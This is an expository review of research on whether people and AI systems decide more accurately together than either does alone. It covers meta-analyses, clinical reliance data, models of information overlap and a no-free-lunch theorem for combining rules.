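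In one task, participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time and people alone 55 per cent. Together they reached 69 per cent, so people would have done better by accepting all the AI's answers. In another task, participants identified birds in photographs. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time and people alone 81 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. The AI raised people's accuracy more on the reviews (by 14 points) than on the birds (by 9), but only the bird task produced synergy, meaning that people and the AI together did better than either alone.

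In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the meta-analysis, the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to believe the AI. This is plausible because someone who is right 55 per cent of the time and overrules an AI that is right 73 per cent of the time will make the decisions less accurate unless she chooses well when to overrule it. But this remains a hypothesis, because the experiments were not designed to test it. Another possible explanation is that people and the AI noticed different things about the birds but much the same things about the reviews.

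The overall average depends on which tasks researchers chose. About two thirds of the effect sizes came from experiments in which the AI alone did better than the person alone. If researchers had studied more tasks like the bird task, the average would have been higher.

### Why explanations and confidence scores made so little difference

Many researchers have tried to improve joint decisions by having the AI explain its answer or state how confident it is. Synergy was −0.25 with an explanation and −0.21 without one. It was −0.12 when people saw the AI's confidence and −0.29 when they did not. Neither difference was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers focus instead on the kind of task, the relative skill of the person and the AI, and how they divide the work.

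Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argued that this conclusion was too hasty. They reviewed all 74 papers to see whether participants had any chance to learn. The typical study lasted one session, with no practice trials and about 30 real ones. Only 10 of the 74 told participants whether an answer had been right. Without this feedback, participants cannot learn which of the AI's explanations to doubt.

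Berger and colleagues separated the studies of explanations by whether participants received feedback. Synergy was 0.30 with feedback (95 per cent credible interval −0.18 to 0.48) and −0.31 without it (−0.48 to −0.11). The positive figure rests on only 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. No study varied feedback within one experiment, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues described the result as correlational and called for experiments that vary feedback directly. The result is still a good reason not to conclude that explanations are useless, though it is less encouraging for doctors, whose feedback comes slowly.

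### What the average leaves out

The most important limit on the meta-analysis is how much its results varied. Vaccaro and colleagues reported an I² of 97.7 per cent for synergy, meaning that almost all the variation between effect sizes came from something other than sampling error. The pair was more accurate than the better of its members in 140 of the 315 effect sizes for accuracy in decision tasks (44 per cent), although the overall average effect was −0.23. A hospital therefore can't use that average to predict how its own doctors and software will perform together.

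The experiments also differ from ordinary work. The participants were crowdworkers, people paid small sums to do tasks online, for 164 of the 370 effect sizes, and researchers mostly built their own platforms and chose their own materials. The analysis includes only experiments that also tested the person and the AI separately, so it excludes tasks that neither could do alone. Working together may be most valuable on those tasks.

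The AI systems were old even when the paper appeared. The review covered studies only up to June 2023, and 107 of the effect sizes involved "shallow" models, which are simpler than the deep neural networks behind current AI. Another 65 involved AI that researchers simulated. Synergy was −0.59 with shallow models and −0.02 with deep ones. Synergy also seemed to improve over time, from −0.56 in papers from 2020 and −0.47 in 2021 to 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023. Neither of the last two figures is distinguishable from zero, and the mix of tasks may have changed as well as the models. Vaccaro and colleagues read the trend as possible progress, though much slower than that of AI.

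Publication bias is a smaller worry for synergy than for augmentation. Statistical tests showed no sign of it for synergy, and if journals did prefer studies in which people and AI worked well together, the true synergy would be lower than −0.23. The tests did show signs of bias for augmentation, so the estimate of 0.64 may be too high.

One referee raised a more basic objection in *Peer Review Information*, Nature Human Behaviour's published file of the referees' reports and the replies. The referee argued that people stay involved in bail decisions and radiology because of rare, catastrophic errors, which an average performance score does not capture. The first version of the paper covered only 25 studies, alongside experiments in which people wrote web-page code with GPT-3, an early large language model, and the referee added that errors at a rate of 1 or even 0.1 per cent can cripple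 a software system.

Suppose the software alone misreads 50 scans in 1,000, missing 10 cancers and raising 40 false alarms. The doctor and software together misread 60, missing 2 cancers and raising 58 false alarms. The pair is less accurate, but if a missed cancer is as bad as 20 false alarms, the software's errors do as much harm as 240 false alarms, and the pair's do as much as 98.

Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point in their reply and recommended measures that weight errors by how much harm they cause. They did not recalculate their 370 effect sizes this way, and most of the original studies probably did not report enough detail to allow it. The meta-analysis therefore cannot show whether people prevent rare disasters.

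Another referee objected to the term "weak synergy" for cases in which a person does better with an AI than alone. The referee wrote that people also do better with Google and PowerPoint, and that the AI gains nothing from the arrangement. The authors changed the term to "human augmentation".

### Results with generative AI

Most people now use newer, generative models, which produce text, code or images on request. Malone thought in 2024 that these might change the results. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, he called the negative average the most surprising finding, but said companies would be wrong to give up on combining people and AI, partly because generative AI was so promising. Vaccaro added that a person can revise a draft with such a system several times, which earlier systems did not allow.

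Two years later the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), tested that expectation in *AutoAnalysis* with a review that covered only experiments with generative AI. AI agents carried out the review, using OpenAI models to search for papers, screen 15,495 records, read the ones that looked relevant and extract the numbers. The October 2026 analysis included 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, almost none of them from the studies in the 2024 analysis.

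| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Augmentation (g) | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Synergy (g) | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |

The overall pattern was the same. The confidence intervals for the two synergy figures overlap, so the figures are not evidence that results have worsened, and the 2026 figure is −0.20 when eight outlying experiments are excluded. Still, generative AI has not produced synergy on average in the experiments that could have detected it.

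Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, about 9 per cent, came with a measurement of the AI alone, so for the rest nobody can say whether the person added anything. Researchers who measure the AI alone may also choose different tasks from those who don't.

As before, people gained more from the AI when it was better than they were. This gap in skill appeared mainly in decision tasks, while in creation tasks people and AI performed about equally well alone. Experiments that divided the labour between the person and the AI reported better results on both measures than those that did not, which gives some support to the 2024 hypothesis. Explanations had made no clear difference in 2024 but were now associated with greater augmentation. The researchers tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and described these analyses as a source of hypotheses.

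The method also has risks. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage by hand, and had a model from another company, Anthropic, check another 30. The Anthropic model agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong figures among those extracted. These are small checks, and models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, which is a common sign of publication bias. The review included only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes time, so many of the experiments probably used models that their makers have since replaced.

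In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) studied people who check whether published results in quantitative social science can be reproduced. Teams with AI assistance did better than teams led by AI, but they had no measurable advantage over people working without AI and detected fewer major errors. Working autonomously, the AI reproduced 37 per cent of the results, which Brodeur and colleagues considered probably a lower bound on what AI can do. In the 2024 analysis, combinations tended to show synergy when people were the better partner, but in this study people were better and AI assistance still gave no measurable benefit.

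Other results are more favourable. Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, reported that mixed groups of people and AI did best at a creative search task, which fits the earlier hint about creation. Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research in which combining diagnoses from doctors and AI models was more accurate than using either kind alone, because the two made different mistakes.

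That success may depend on how the diagnoses were combined. Berger and colleagues noted that synergy is well documented when researchers collect independent judgments from people and an AI and combine them statistically. It is much less dependable when a person sees the AI's answer and decides what to do with it, as a doctor does when software advises her.

### Is synergy the right yardstick?

Some researchers now doubt that synergy deserves so much attention. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, used the word "complementarity", as many papers do, and began with the usual definition. Simplified, it is a test with two outcomes:

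complementarity = 1 if error(together) < the smaller of error(person) and error(AI), and 0 otherwise

They raised four objections to treating this as the gold standard. The first was that the idea has little theory behind it. The definition covers whether a pair did better, but not how its members compared and reconciled their answers.

They also objected that researchers can apply the test only once they know the right answers, so it can't help a doctor decide whether to believe the software about the scan in front of her. It also doesn't show whether a doctor and software that passed last year would still pass after the software is updated or the doctor picks up new habits.

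Their third objection was that the test is relative and measures only accuracy. A pair that is wrong 43 per cent of the time passes if the person alone is wrong 45 per cent of the time and the AI alone 44 per cent. A pair that is wrong 1 per cent of the time fails if the AI alone is also wrong 1 per cent of the time, even though any patient would prefer the second pair. Because the test uses the total error rate, a pair can also pass while making more mistakes about one group of patients.

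The last objection was that complementarity ignores the size of the gain and the effort it takes. Preventing one error in 1,000 scans counts the same as preventing 100, and it doesn't matter whether the doctor spends ten extra seconds or ten extra minutes on each scan. Ferrario and colleagues wanted researchers to aim for "efficient complementarity", in which the gain is worth the effort.

They argued that a patient, student or regulator can reasonably accept an answer that a person and an AI produced together when the process behind it is reliable. A pair's record of often beating both of its members on a task is still evidence of reliability. So is evidence that the results hold up after updates, that the task measures what it should, and that competent people supervise it.

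Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, likewise wanted to judge more than accuracy, including fairness, whether people keep real control, and whether anyone can trace who contributed what. They suggested that a slightly less accurate AI could lead to better decisions overall if people understood it better. Riedl and Weidmann, in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, kept the word "synergy" but asked who benefits from AI and on what tasks, which a single average cannot show.

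Others have kept synergy as the goal. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) assumed that people and AI will work together on important decisions. They saw the main challenge as structuring that work to achieve "true complementarity". Ferrario and colleagues considered this framework useful but too general to guide designers.

Much of the criticism is about using accuracy as the measure, and doesn't rule out comparing the team with the person and the AI alone. Ferrario and colleagues conceded that the definition works equally well with measures of value other than error. A hospital could count a missed cancer as 20 false alarms, add the cost of the doctor's time, and still ask whether the doctor and the software do better together than either does alone. Vaccaro and colleagues had recommended much the same in their reply to the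 referee. Critics are right that the test measures only past performance, but so does every measure of accuracy, including the ones hospitals already use to choose software.

Comparing results with those of the AI alone is useful even where nobody intends to let the AI decide alone. A travel site that compared its reviewers only with their own earlier work would see their accuracy rise from 55 to 69 per cent and probably be satisfied, without finding out that they lost 4 points by overruling the AI. Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that organisations tend to overestimate how well their systems work, and recommended randomised experiments that test the person, the AI and the combination. A hospital could still keep its doctors in charge after such an experiment, but it would know how much accuracy it gives up by doing so, and could judge whether fewer missed cancers, or a doctor who can answer for the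 decision, justify the loss.

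## When can a joint decision beat both the person and the AI?

Because results vary so much between experiments, several groups of researchers have tried to work out mathematically what must be true for a pair to beat both of its members. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses the outcomes of decisions, counting how often each party corrected the other's mistakes. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) considers the evidence behind the decisions, and how much information the AI has that the person lacks.

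### Who corrects whom

A doctor's first answer, the software's advice and her final decision can each be right or wrong, which gives the same eight patterns that researchers use to score appropriate reliance. Campagner and colleagues called these reliance patterns and used them to derive conditions for synergy without assuming anything about how the doctor thinks or how much weight she gives the advice.

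The table shows how often each pattern occurred in two of the analysed studies. In one, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with help from a simulated AI. In the other, 21 endoscopists, doctors who examine the gut with a camera, judged video clips of colorectal lesions with help from a real AI tool.

| First answer | AI's answer | Final decision | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
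|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | 245 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 238 | 251 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 46 | 827 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 21 | 540 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 202 | 954 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 11 | 173 |
| Right | Right | Right | 947 | 6,464 |

The comparison between the final decisions and the AI's answers depends only on the rows in which one was right and the other wrong. In the knee study, the final decision was right and the AI wrong 203 times (202 + 1), and the AI was right and the final decision wrong 249 times (238 + 11). The radiologists with the AI therefore got 46 fewer cases right than the AI alone.

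The comparison is simpler if the doctor never departs from an answer that she and the software share. Campagner and colleagues call this property Agreement. It empties the second and seventh rows of the table, and what remains depends on two conditions:

- **Human correction.** When the final decision sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more often than not. In the table, the sixth row must be larger than the third.
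- **Algorithmic correction.** When the final decision sides with the AI against the person, the AI is right more often than not. The fourth row must be larger than the fifth.

Their main theorem is that, under Agreement, a pair achieves synergy exactly when both conditions hold. The pair needs human correction to beat the AI, because the final decision differs from the AI's answer only when the doctor has overruled it. It needs algorithmic correction to beat the doctor, because the final decision differs from her first answer only when she has deferred to the AI.

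Agreement alone guarantees very little. If the doctor and the software are each right slightly more than half the time, and make their mistakes independently, they will both be right on slightly more than a quarter of the scans. The doctor could settle every disagreement the wrong way, so the rule guarantees correct decisions on only that slightly more than a quarter.

In the knee study, the radiologists correctly overruled the AI 202 times and wrongly overruled it 238 times, so the human correction condition failed. They gave way to the AI correctly 46 times and wrongly 21 times, so the algorithmic correction condition held. Together, the radiologists and the AI had an accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.76 for the radiologists alone and 0.80 for the AI alone. In the colorectal study, the endoscopists correctly overruled the AI 954 times and wrongly overruled it 251 times, and they gave way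 to it correctly 827 times and wrongly 540 times. Both conditions held, and accuracy was 0.80 for the two together, 0.77 for the endoscopists alone and 0.73 for the AI alone.

Strictly, neither study satisfied Agreement. The radiologists departed from a shared answer 12 times and the endoscopists 418 times. Campagner and colleagues therefore also proved a version of the theorem that holds without it. Writing each pattern as three digits, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, in the order of the first three columns, a pair achieves synergy exactly when

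n(101) − n(010) > n(110) − n(001), and

n(011) − n(100) > n(110) − n(001)

Here n counts the cases with each pattern. The left-hand sides are the margins of human and algorithmic correction. The right-hand side is the number of shared right answers that the doctor made wrong, minus the number of shared errors that the doctor corrected. In the colorectal study the margins were 703 and 287, and the right-hand side was 173 − 245 = −72. It is unclear why the endoscopists so often rejected an answer that they and the AI had both given. A second look at the clip may have changed some minds regardless of the AI's answer.

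A pair that beats its better member has beaten both. Under Agreement, whether it does so depends only on human correction when the AI is better, and only on algorithmic correction when the person is better. For hospitals that buy software because it outperforms their doctors, synergy therefore depends on whether the doctors' objections are mostly justified.

### Seven clinical datasets

Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to seven sets of clinical data. In every study, clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The first three columns of figures in the table below show the accuracy of each of these. The remaining columns are calculated from the counts in those studies, and the last two show the rates of appropriate reliance when the AI's advice was correct and when it was wrong.

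| Study | Person | AI | Together | Overruled AI rightly / wrongly | Gave way rightly / wrongly | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 | 16% | 91% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 | 41% | 86% |
| Endoscopy, risk of bleeding | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 | 37% | 85% |
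| Endoscopy, inflamed lesions | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 | 34% | 85% |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 | 81% | 90% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 | 34% | 78% |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 | 77% | 64% |

Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies, those on spinal X-rays, ulcerative colitis and colorectal endoscopy. Algorithmic correction held in all seven, but human correction held only in those three. The clinicians were slightly better than the AI in the three studies with synergy, and the AI was better in the other four. This matches what Vaccaro and colleagues found across 106 experiments.

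In the four failed studies, human correction seems to have failed because clinicians overruled the AI too readily. When only the AI was right, they kept their own wrong answer in 59 to 84 per cent of cases. When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they gave up their answer in only 9 to 15 per cent of cases. Campagner and colleagues, who reported these counts, instead described the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

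A more accurate AI also leaves a person fewer errors to correct, and a larger share of her objections are mistakes. In the bleeding study, only the AI was right in 1,025 cases and only the clinician in 485. Even if clinicians had kept all 485 of those correct answers, they would have been less accurate than the AI unless they had also accepted more than half of its 1,025 corrections.

Sometimes the pair would need to improve only a little to beat the AI. The knee radiologists accepted 46 of the 284 corrections that the AI could have given them. Each further correction would have added one right answer, so they would have overtaken the AI by accepting 93 in total, about a third. In the study of inflamed lesions, the pair fell short of the AI by 21 decisions out of 4,480.

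The two reliance rates alone don't determine whether a pair has synergy, because the number of cases each rate applies to also matters. Suppose that only the software is right on 100 scans and only the doctor is right on 40. She accepts 60 of the software's 100 corrections and keeps 30 of her 40 right answers, so she follows right advice and rejects wrong advice more often than not. But she overrules the software wrongly 40 times and rightly only 30 times, so the pair gets 10 fewer scans right than the software alone. The reverse happened in the colitis study, where clinicians accepted only 34 per cent of the AI's corrections, but the pair still beat both members because the clinicians were usually right when they overruled it. Campagner and colleagues concluded that appropriate reliance is neither necessary nor sufficient for synergy, although it becomes sufficient under extra conditions.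 One such condition, given Agreement, is that people reject right advice exactly as often as they give up right answers.

The seven datasets are a fairly weak test of the theory. Both studies that used a real AI showed synergy, but only one of the five that simulated the AI did. With so few studies, this could be chance, or it could mean that researchers put simulated mistakes on different cases from the ones real systems get wrong. The X-ray study had the largest gain but only 288 decisions. Its seven orthopaedists would have made 84 decisions in one pass through the 12 images, so the data probably pool several versions of the test.

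A more basic limit is that the conditions restate what synergy is. Anyone who has the counts can calculate the accuracy of the person, the AI and the pair, and see whether the pair did best. Splitting the result into two corrections would show a hospital whether its doctors object too often or give way too often, but not why.

### New evidence and repeated evidence

Amin and colleagues looked for the cause in the evidence that each party holds. They measured the value of information by how far it could reduce a person's expected loss, a number for how costly her mistakes are, if she used the information perfectly. The marginal value of an AI's information is the further reduction it offers to someone who already has her own. For a family of loss functions that includes squared error, they proved that

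benefit of the AI = marginal value of its information − cost of misusing it

The loss from misuse is the expected gap between the person's decision and the one a perfect reasoner would make from the same evidence. When this loss exceeds the AI's marginal value, the person would do better without the AI.

One of their examples shows how large the marginal value can be. A disease affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and a program each detect 70 per cent of those who have it and raise a false alarm for 1 per cent of those who don't, and they draw on different evidence. If one flags a patient and the other's answer is unknown, the patient has a 6.5 per cent chance of being ill, probably too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient, the chance is 83.1 per cent. Either source might therefore never change the hospital's decision on its own, but the two together would.

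Suppose instead that the program responds to the same features of the image as the doctor, so that it flags exactly the patients she flags. Its flag then adds no information, and the chance is still 6.5 per cent. A doctor who took the flag as independent confirmation would put the chance at 83.1 per cent. This mistake, treating sources that draw on the same evidence as independent, is called correlation neglect. Economists had already observed it when people combine reports from several human sources.

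Most real cases lie between these two. Amin and colleagues treated all the evidence about a patient as a large pool of small cues, with the doctor having some and the AI having some. The information overlap, λ (lambda), is the share of the AI's cues that the doctor also has. If the AI has 100 cues and the doctor has 70 of them, λ is 0.7.

### From the doctor, to the pair, to the software

Their main calculation concerns a person who is estimating a quantity, such as the width of a tumour, and whose loss is the square of her error. They measured the strength of each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors, so that a more precise source has a higher number. If she neglects correlation completely, her expected loss with the AI's help is

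loss = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

The symbols have the following meanings:

- τ_0 is the precision of what she knows before examining the patient, for example how wide such tumours usually are.
- τ_H is the precision of her own reading, with H for human.
- τ_A is the precision of the AI's estimate.
- T is the total precision that she believes she has, because she adds up the three sources as if they were independent.
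- λ is the information overlap.

The first part of the formula, 1/T, is the loss she would have if the sources really were independent. The second part is the penalty for overlap, which is proportional to λ. The doctor alone has a loss of 1/(τ_0 + τ_H), and the AI alone has a loss of 1/(τ_0 + τ_A).

Suppose τ_0 = 1, τ_H = 4 and λ = 0.7. When the doctor decides alone, her loss is 1/5, or 0.200. With a weak AI (τ_A = 1), T is 6 and her loss is 1/6 + (2 × 0.7 × 1)/36 = 0.167 + 0.039 = 0.206, slightly higher than when she decides alone. The table adds two stronger AIs and the loss of a perfect reasoner who has the same evidence and allows for the overlap.

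| AI's precision (τ_A) | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI | Perfect reasoner with both | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.206 | 0.196 | Doctor |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.180 | 0.175 | Doctor with AI |
| 5.5 | 0.200 | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.153 | AI |

With these numbers, the doctor alone decides best until the AI's precision passes 2. From there until the AI's precision reaches about 4.8, the pair has synergy, meaning it does better than either the doctor or the AI alone. Above that, the AI alone decides best.

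The marginal value of the AI's information is the doctor's loss alone minus the perfect reasoner's loss, and it rises from 0.004 to 0.025 to 0.047 across the three rows. The loss from misuse is the real doctor's loss with the AI minus the perfect reasoner's, and it goes from 0.010 to 0.005 to 0.012. So when the AI is weak, the doctor loses more by misusing its information than she could gain from it. The loss from misuse is smallest in the middle row because the doctor and the AI are equally precise there. A perfect reasoner would weight their two estimates equally, as the doctor does, so her only mistake is giving too little weight to what she knew beforehand.

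The perfect reasoner does at least as well as both the doctor and the AI in every row. This is true throughout the model, so Amin and colleagues attribute every failure of synergy to how people use the AI's information.

Overlap determines which of these stages exist. If λ is below 0.5, even a weak AI helps, because most of its information is new to the doctor. In this example, if λ is above 0.9, the pair is never the best choice, so the hospital should use the doctor until the AI outperforms her and then use the AI. The 0.9 limit depends on how the doctor's precision compares with her prior knowledge, but the 0.5 limit does not.

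Amin and colleagues argued that overlap stays mostly the same as AI improves. If a new version of the software draws more cues at random from the same pool, such as medical records, the share of its cues that the doctor already knows stays constant. Overlap would change if the software gained a new kind of input or the doctor began to attend to different things. The researchers suggested reducing overlap by training AI systems to predict what people miss.

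They also concluded that automation is eventually unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. But their model allows an exception, because some cues, such as how a patient moves or what she says about her pain, may never reach the software. If the cues it can use limit its precision to 4.5, it will never reach the 4.8 at which it would overtake the pair in the example. The pair would then remain the best choice, even with a doctor who double-counts. Whether automation eventually does better than the pair therefore depends on how much of the doctor's evidence the software can obtain, as well as on how well she reasons.

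### A test on physics, mathematics and moral questions

MIT announced a test of these ideas on 30 November 2026. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the model to questions with two possible answers and adds a second human weakness. Its team includes all the researchers from the earlier study. Besides being more or less aware of the overlap, a person may give the AI's evidence too little or too much weight. The paper calls this weight trust, but in trust research it is closer to reliance, because it measures how far the AI moves the decision.

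The two weaknesses can partly cancel out, because someone who double-counts shared evidence does less damage if she also underweights the AI. Suppose 90 per cent of the AI's evidence overlaps with hers and she ignores the overlap. The AI then needs at least 80 per cent of her capability to help her if she gives it full weight, but only 60 per cent if she gives it half weight. However, underweighting a strong AI wastes more of its help, so the AI alone starts to outperform the pair at a lower level of capability.

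The data came from ChatBench, a 2025 experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker had help from either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Kong and colleagues used the cases in which a worker answered first, stated their confidence, saw the AI's response and answered again. That left 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers.

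Workers were much more accurate with GPT-4o or Llama than alone, but neither pairing was clearly more accurate than the AI alone. Workers were right 61.2 per cent of the time alone and 82.4 per cent with an AI. Those using GPT-4o were right 85.1 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o alone was right 88.4 per cent of the time, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). Workers using Llama scored 79.5 per cent and Llama alone scored 78.7 per cent, which is practically a tie.

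Kong and colleagues estimated that workers gave the AI's evidence only 28.5 per cent of the weight that a perfect reasoner would have (95 per cent confidence interval 24.6 to 32.2). Workers underweighted both AIs to a similar degree, so the two results differed mostly because of the AIs' capabilities. This is further evidence that people lose accuracy by sticking to their own answers, as the clinicians did in the four failed studies.

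Overlap was low, at 0.071 for GPT-4o and 0.127 for Llama. By subject, it was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. Kong and colleagues suggested that people and AIs share more cues in mathematics and follow more individual lines of reasoning on moral questions. The moral estimate deserves caution because it depends on workers' stated confidence and on a fixed answer key, which people may reasonably dispute. The estimate could also come out near zero if workers' confidence on moral questions had little to do with the quality of their evidence.

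The experiment is therefore a weak test of the most striking prediction, that a weak AI can make people worse through double-counting. At the measured level of trust, that would require an overlap above about 0.86 even for a worker who ignored overlap entirely, and the highest estimate for any subject was 0.20. The data ruled out complete correlation neglect but could not show how much of the overlap workers noticed. Kong and colleagues also used measured accuracies to decide whether each AI belonged in the region where the pair is best or the region where the AI is best, so the model did not predict these placements in advance.

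Kong and colleagues simulated how better use of the AI might affect accuracy. Whenever a worker and the AI disagreed, they replaced the worker's final answer with whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. For GPT-4o, the rule sided with the AI in about 92 per cent of disagreements, whereas real workers had done so in 70 per cent. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points to 87.7 per cent, still just below GPT-4o alone. For Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers. Workers who read the AI's reasoning can sometimes see that it is wrong, which the rule doesn't take into account.

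*A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, MIT's announcement (Zewe, 2026), opens by claiming that even the most capable AI assistant won't improve the accuracy of someone who doesn't realise it is telling them what they already know. In the model, this is true only if the overlap is complete. With any less overlap, a sufficiently capable AI improves the accuracy of a person who neglects correlation, though the AI alone may be more accurate still. The announcement is also more definite than the data about whether people double-count. In ChatBench, the measured problem was that people gave the AI too little weight.

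### Why no fixed rule is always safe

If people combine evidence badly, a hospital might replace the doctor's final judgment with a formula. The formula could take a probability of cancer from the doctor and another from the software, then use the more confident one or average the two. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that no such formula is safe in general, even when both sets of probabilities are perfectly calibrated, so that, for example, 70% of the patients given a 70% probability have cancer.

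Peng and colleagues assumed that the person and the AI are both calibrated. For example, of all the scans to which a doctor gives a 90 per cent chance of cancer, 90 per cent show cancer, and the same holds for every other probability and for the software. A collaboration strategy is any fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no. They called a strategy reliable if it is never less accurate than the worse of the two parties, which is a much weaker requirement than beating both. They proved that every reliable strategy essentially always follows the same party. Any rule that truly combines the two probabilities will therefore be less accurate than both parties in some settings.

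An example with two hospitals shows why. Each has 200 scans, and in each the doctor and the software give probabilities of either 90 or 30 per cent.

| Doctor's probability | Software's probability | Scans | Cancers in hospital A | Cancers in hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| 90% | 30% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 30% | 90% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 30% | 30% | 90 | 30 | 20 |

The doctor and the software are both calibrated in both hospitals. The doctor gives 100 scans a 90 per cent chance of cancer, and 90 of them are cancers. The doctor gives another 100 a 30 per cent chance, and 30 of them are cancers. The software does the same. Each alone is right on 160 of the 200 scans, or 80 per cent.

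Now suppose both hospitals follow whichever party is more confident. This rule calls every scan in the first three rows cancer. In hospital B it is right on 170 scans (85 per cent), which is synergy. In hospital A it is right on 150 (75 per cent), worse than the doctor or the software alone. Averaging the two estimates gives the same answers, because the average of 90 and 30 is 60, which is still above 50. A rule that calls a scan cancer only when both parties suspect it reverses the results, with 170 right in hospital A and 150 in hospital B.

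The probabilities are the same at both hospitals, and so is the rate at which the doctor and the software disagree. The hospitals differ in whether the doctor or the software is right in those disagreements. The software's 90 per cent is accurate over all the scans that receive it, but not over the few that the doctor has doubts about.

Peng and colleagues found one exception. If a calibrated party is completely certain, the other's opinion cannot matter, so it is always safe to follow the certain one. They suggested having one party make the decisions and the other intervene only to correct obvious errors. The guarantee does not hold if the party is only 95 or 99 per cent certain. The exception is therefore rather narrow in a hospital, where few doctors or programs can justifiably be completely certain about a difficult scan.

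Outside the exception, beating both the person and the AI requires some further assumption or knowledge. One option is to assume independence, as in Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which holds that a majority of jurors is more accurate than any single juror if each is right more often than not and they vote independently. The rare-disease example also relied on independence. Peng and colleagues thought that one could not generally ensure independence between a person and an AI. The other option is to learn from past cases how the two parties' answers relate to each other and to the truth. Hospital A could find from its records that there is no cancer when its doctor and software disagree, and then adopt the rule that suits it. Deferral rules use such data to decide whether the person or the AI gets each case.

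This result is consistent with the claim that a perfect reasoner with an AI never does worse than either party alone. The perfect reasoner in Amin and colleagues' model knows how the two sources overlap, and the strategies in the theorem cannot use that knowledge. The theorem does not apply to Campagner and colleagues' approach for a different reason: their final decision depends on the details of the case as well as on the two answers. They described Peng and colleagues' result as covering rules based on overall accuracy, but this is too narrow, because the theorem also covers rules that use each party's probability for the individual case.

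The theorem is about guarantees and doesn't show how often a combining rule fails in practice. The settings where a rule fails may be rare. The theorem also counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal errors.

### What the models assume away

All these models simplify what happens when a doctor uses software. The framework of Amin and colleagues assumes that the doctor knows how precise she and the software each are and misjudges only the overlap, but a real doctor may be wrong about all three. The formula also assumes bell-shaped errors and a squared loss, and Amin and colleagues have not yet measured overlap in a hospital. Kong and colleagues warned that their estimates come from crowdworkers answering test questions and may not carry over to medicine or hiring. They recommended treating the framework as a starting point and validating it in each field.

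The models also treat the exchange as a single step in which the doctor receives an answer and decides. In a discussion, she could ask what the software's answer is based on and learn that it had used only the image she had already studied. She would then know something about how much her information overlaps with the software's, which the doctor in the formula doesn't know. Amin and colleagues left repeated interaction, in which people might learn this gradually, to future work.

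The most doubtful assumption may be that the doctor's own evidence is the same with or without the software. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran an online fact-checking experiment and found that people put in less effort when the AI showed them a confident prediction. Participants also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated their own accuracy.

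A small drop in the doctor's effort can cancel the benefit of the AI. In the earlier example with τ_A = 4, the doctor with the AI had a loss of 0.180, against 0.200 for either alone. Suppose she looks at the scan less carefully because the software has already given an answer, so that her own precision falls from 4 to 3 while the overlap stays at 0.7. The loss becomes 1/8 + (2 × 0.7 × 4)/64 = 0.125 + 0.0875, or about 0.213. The pair now does worse than either the software alone or the doctor reading the scan carefully without it.

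## Why do people follow wrong advice and reject right advice?

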